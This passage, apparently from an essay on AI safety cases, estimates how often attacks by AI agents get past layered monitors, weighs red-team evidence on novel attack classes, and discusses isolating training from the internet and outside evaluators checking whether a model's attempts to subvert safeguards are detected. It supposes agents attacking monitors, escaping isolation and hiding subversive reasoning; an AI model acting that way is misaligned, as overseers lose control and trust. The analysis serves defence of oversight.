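Here u is the share of attacks that are novel, k the chance that a familiar attack gets past every layer, and v the chance that a novel one does. In the three-layer example, u is 5%, k is 0.0125% and v is 51.2%, so the overall chance that an attack gets through is 2.6%. A developer with no evidence about v should assume that it is 100%, which raises the overall chance to about 5%. Better protection against familiar attacks can't bring it below 5%. The developer also has to justify its value for u, which may rise as agents become more capable.

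A red team could provide evidence about v by trying secret classes of attack on the whole system instead of on a single monitor. If 30 independent classes all failed to get through, v could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. With u at 5%, the total would be below about 0.5%. But this bound assumes that future agents will invent attacks like the red team's.

Blocked attempts also provide evidence. Mowshowitz wants developers to count them as misalignment incidents. If developers also recorded how many layers each attempt got past, they could check whether the layers fail independently before an attack got past all of them. In the three-layer example, the second layer misses 39% of the attacks that got past the first, but only 8.75% of all attacks. A gap that large would show that the layers' miss rates can't safely be multiplied together.

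A safety case can also rely on claims that don't depend on how an agent attacks. OpenAI now thinks that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. If the training system has no outside connection, developers don't have to predict what an agent would do with one. They still have to show that no connection exists and estimate what an agent could damage inside the boundary.

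Outside reviewers may notice assumptions that the developer has overlooked. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Among other things, they will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model trying to subvert its safeguards. Apollo says its published reports will include the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
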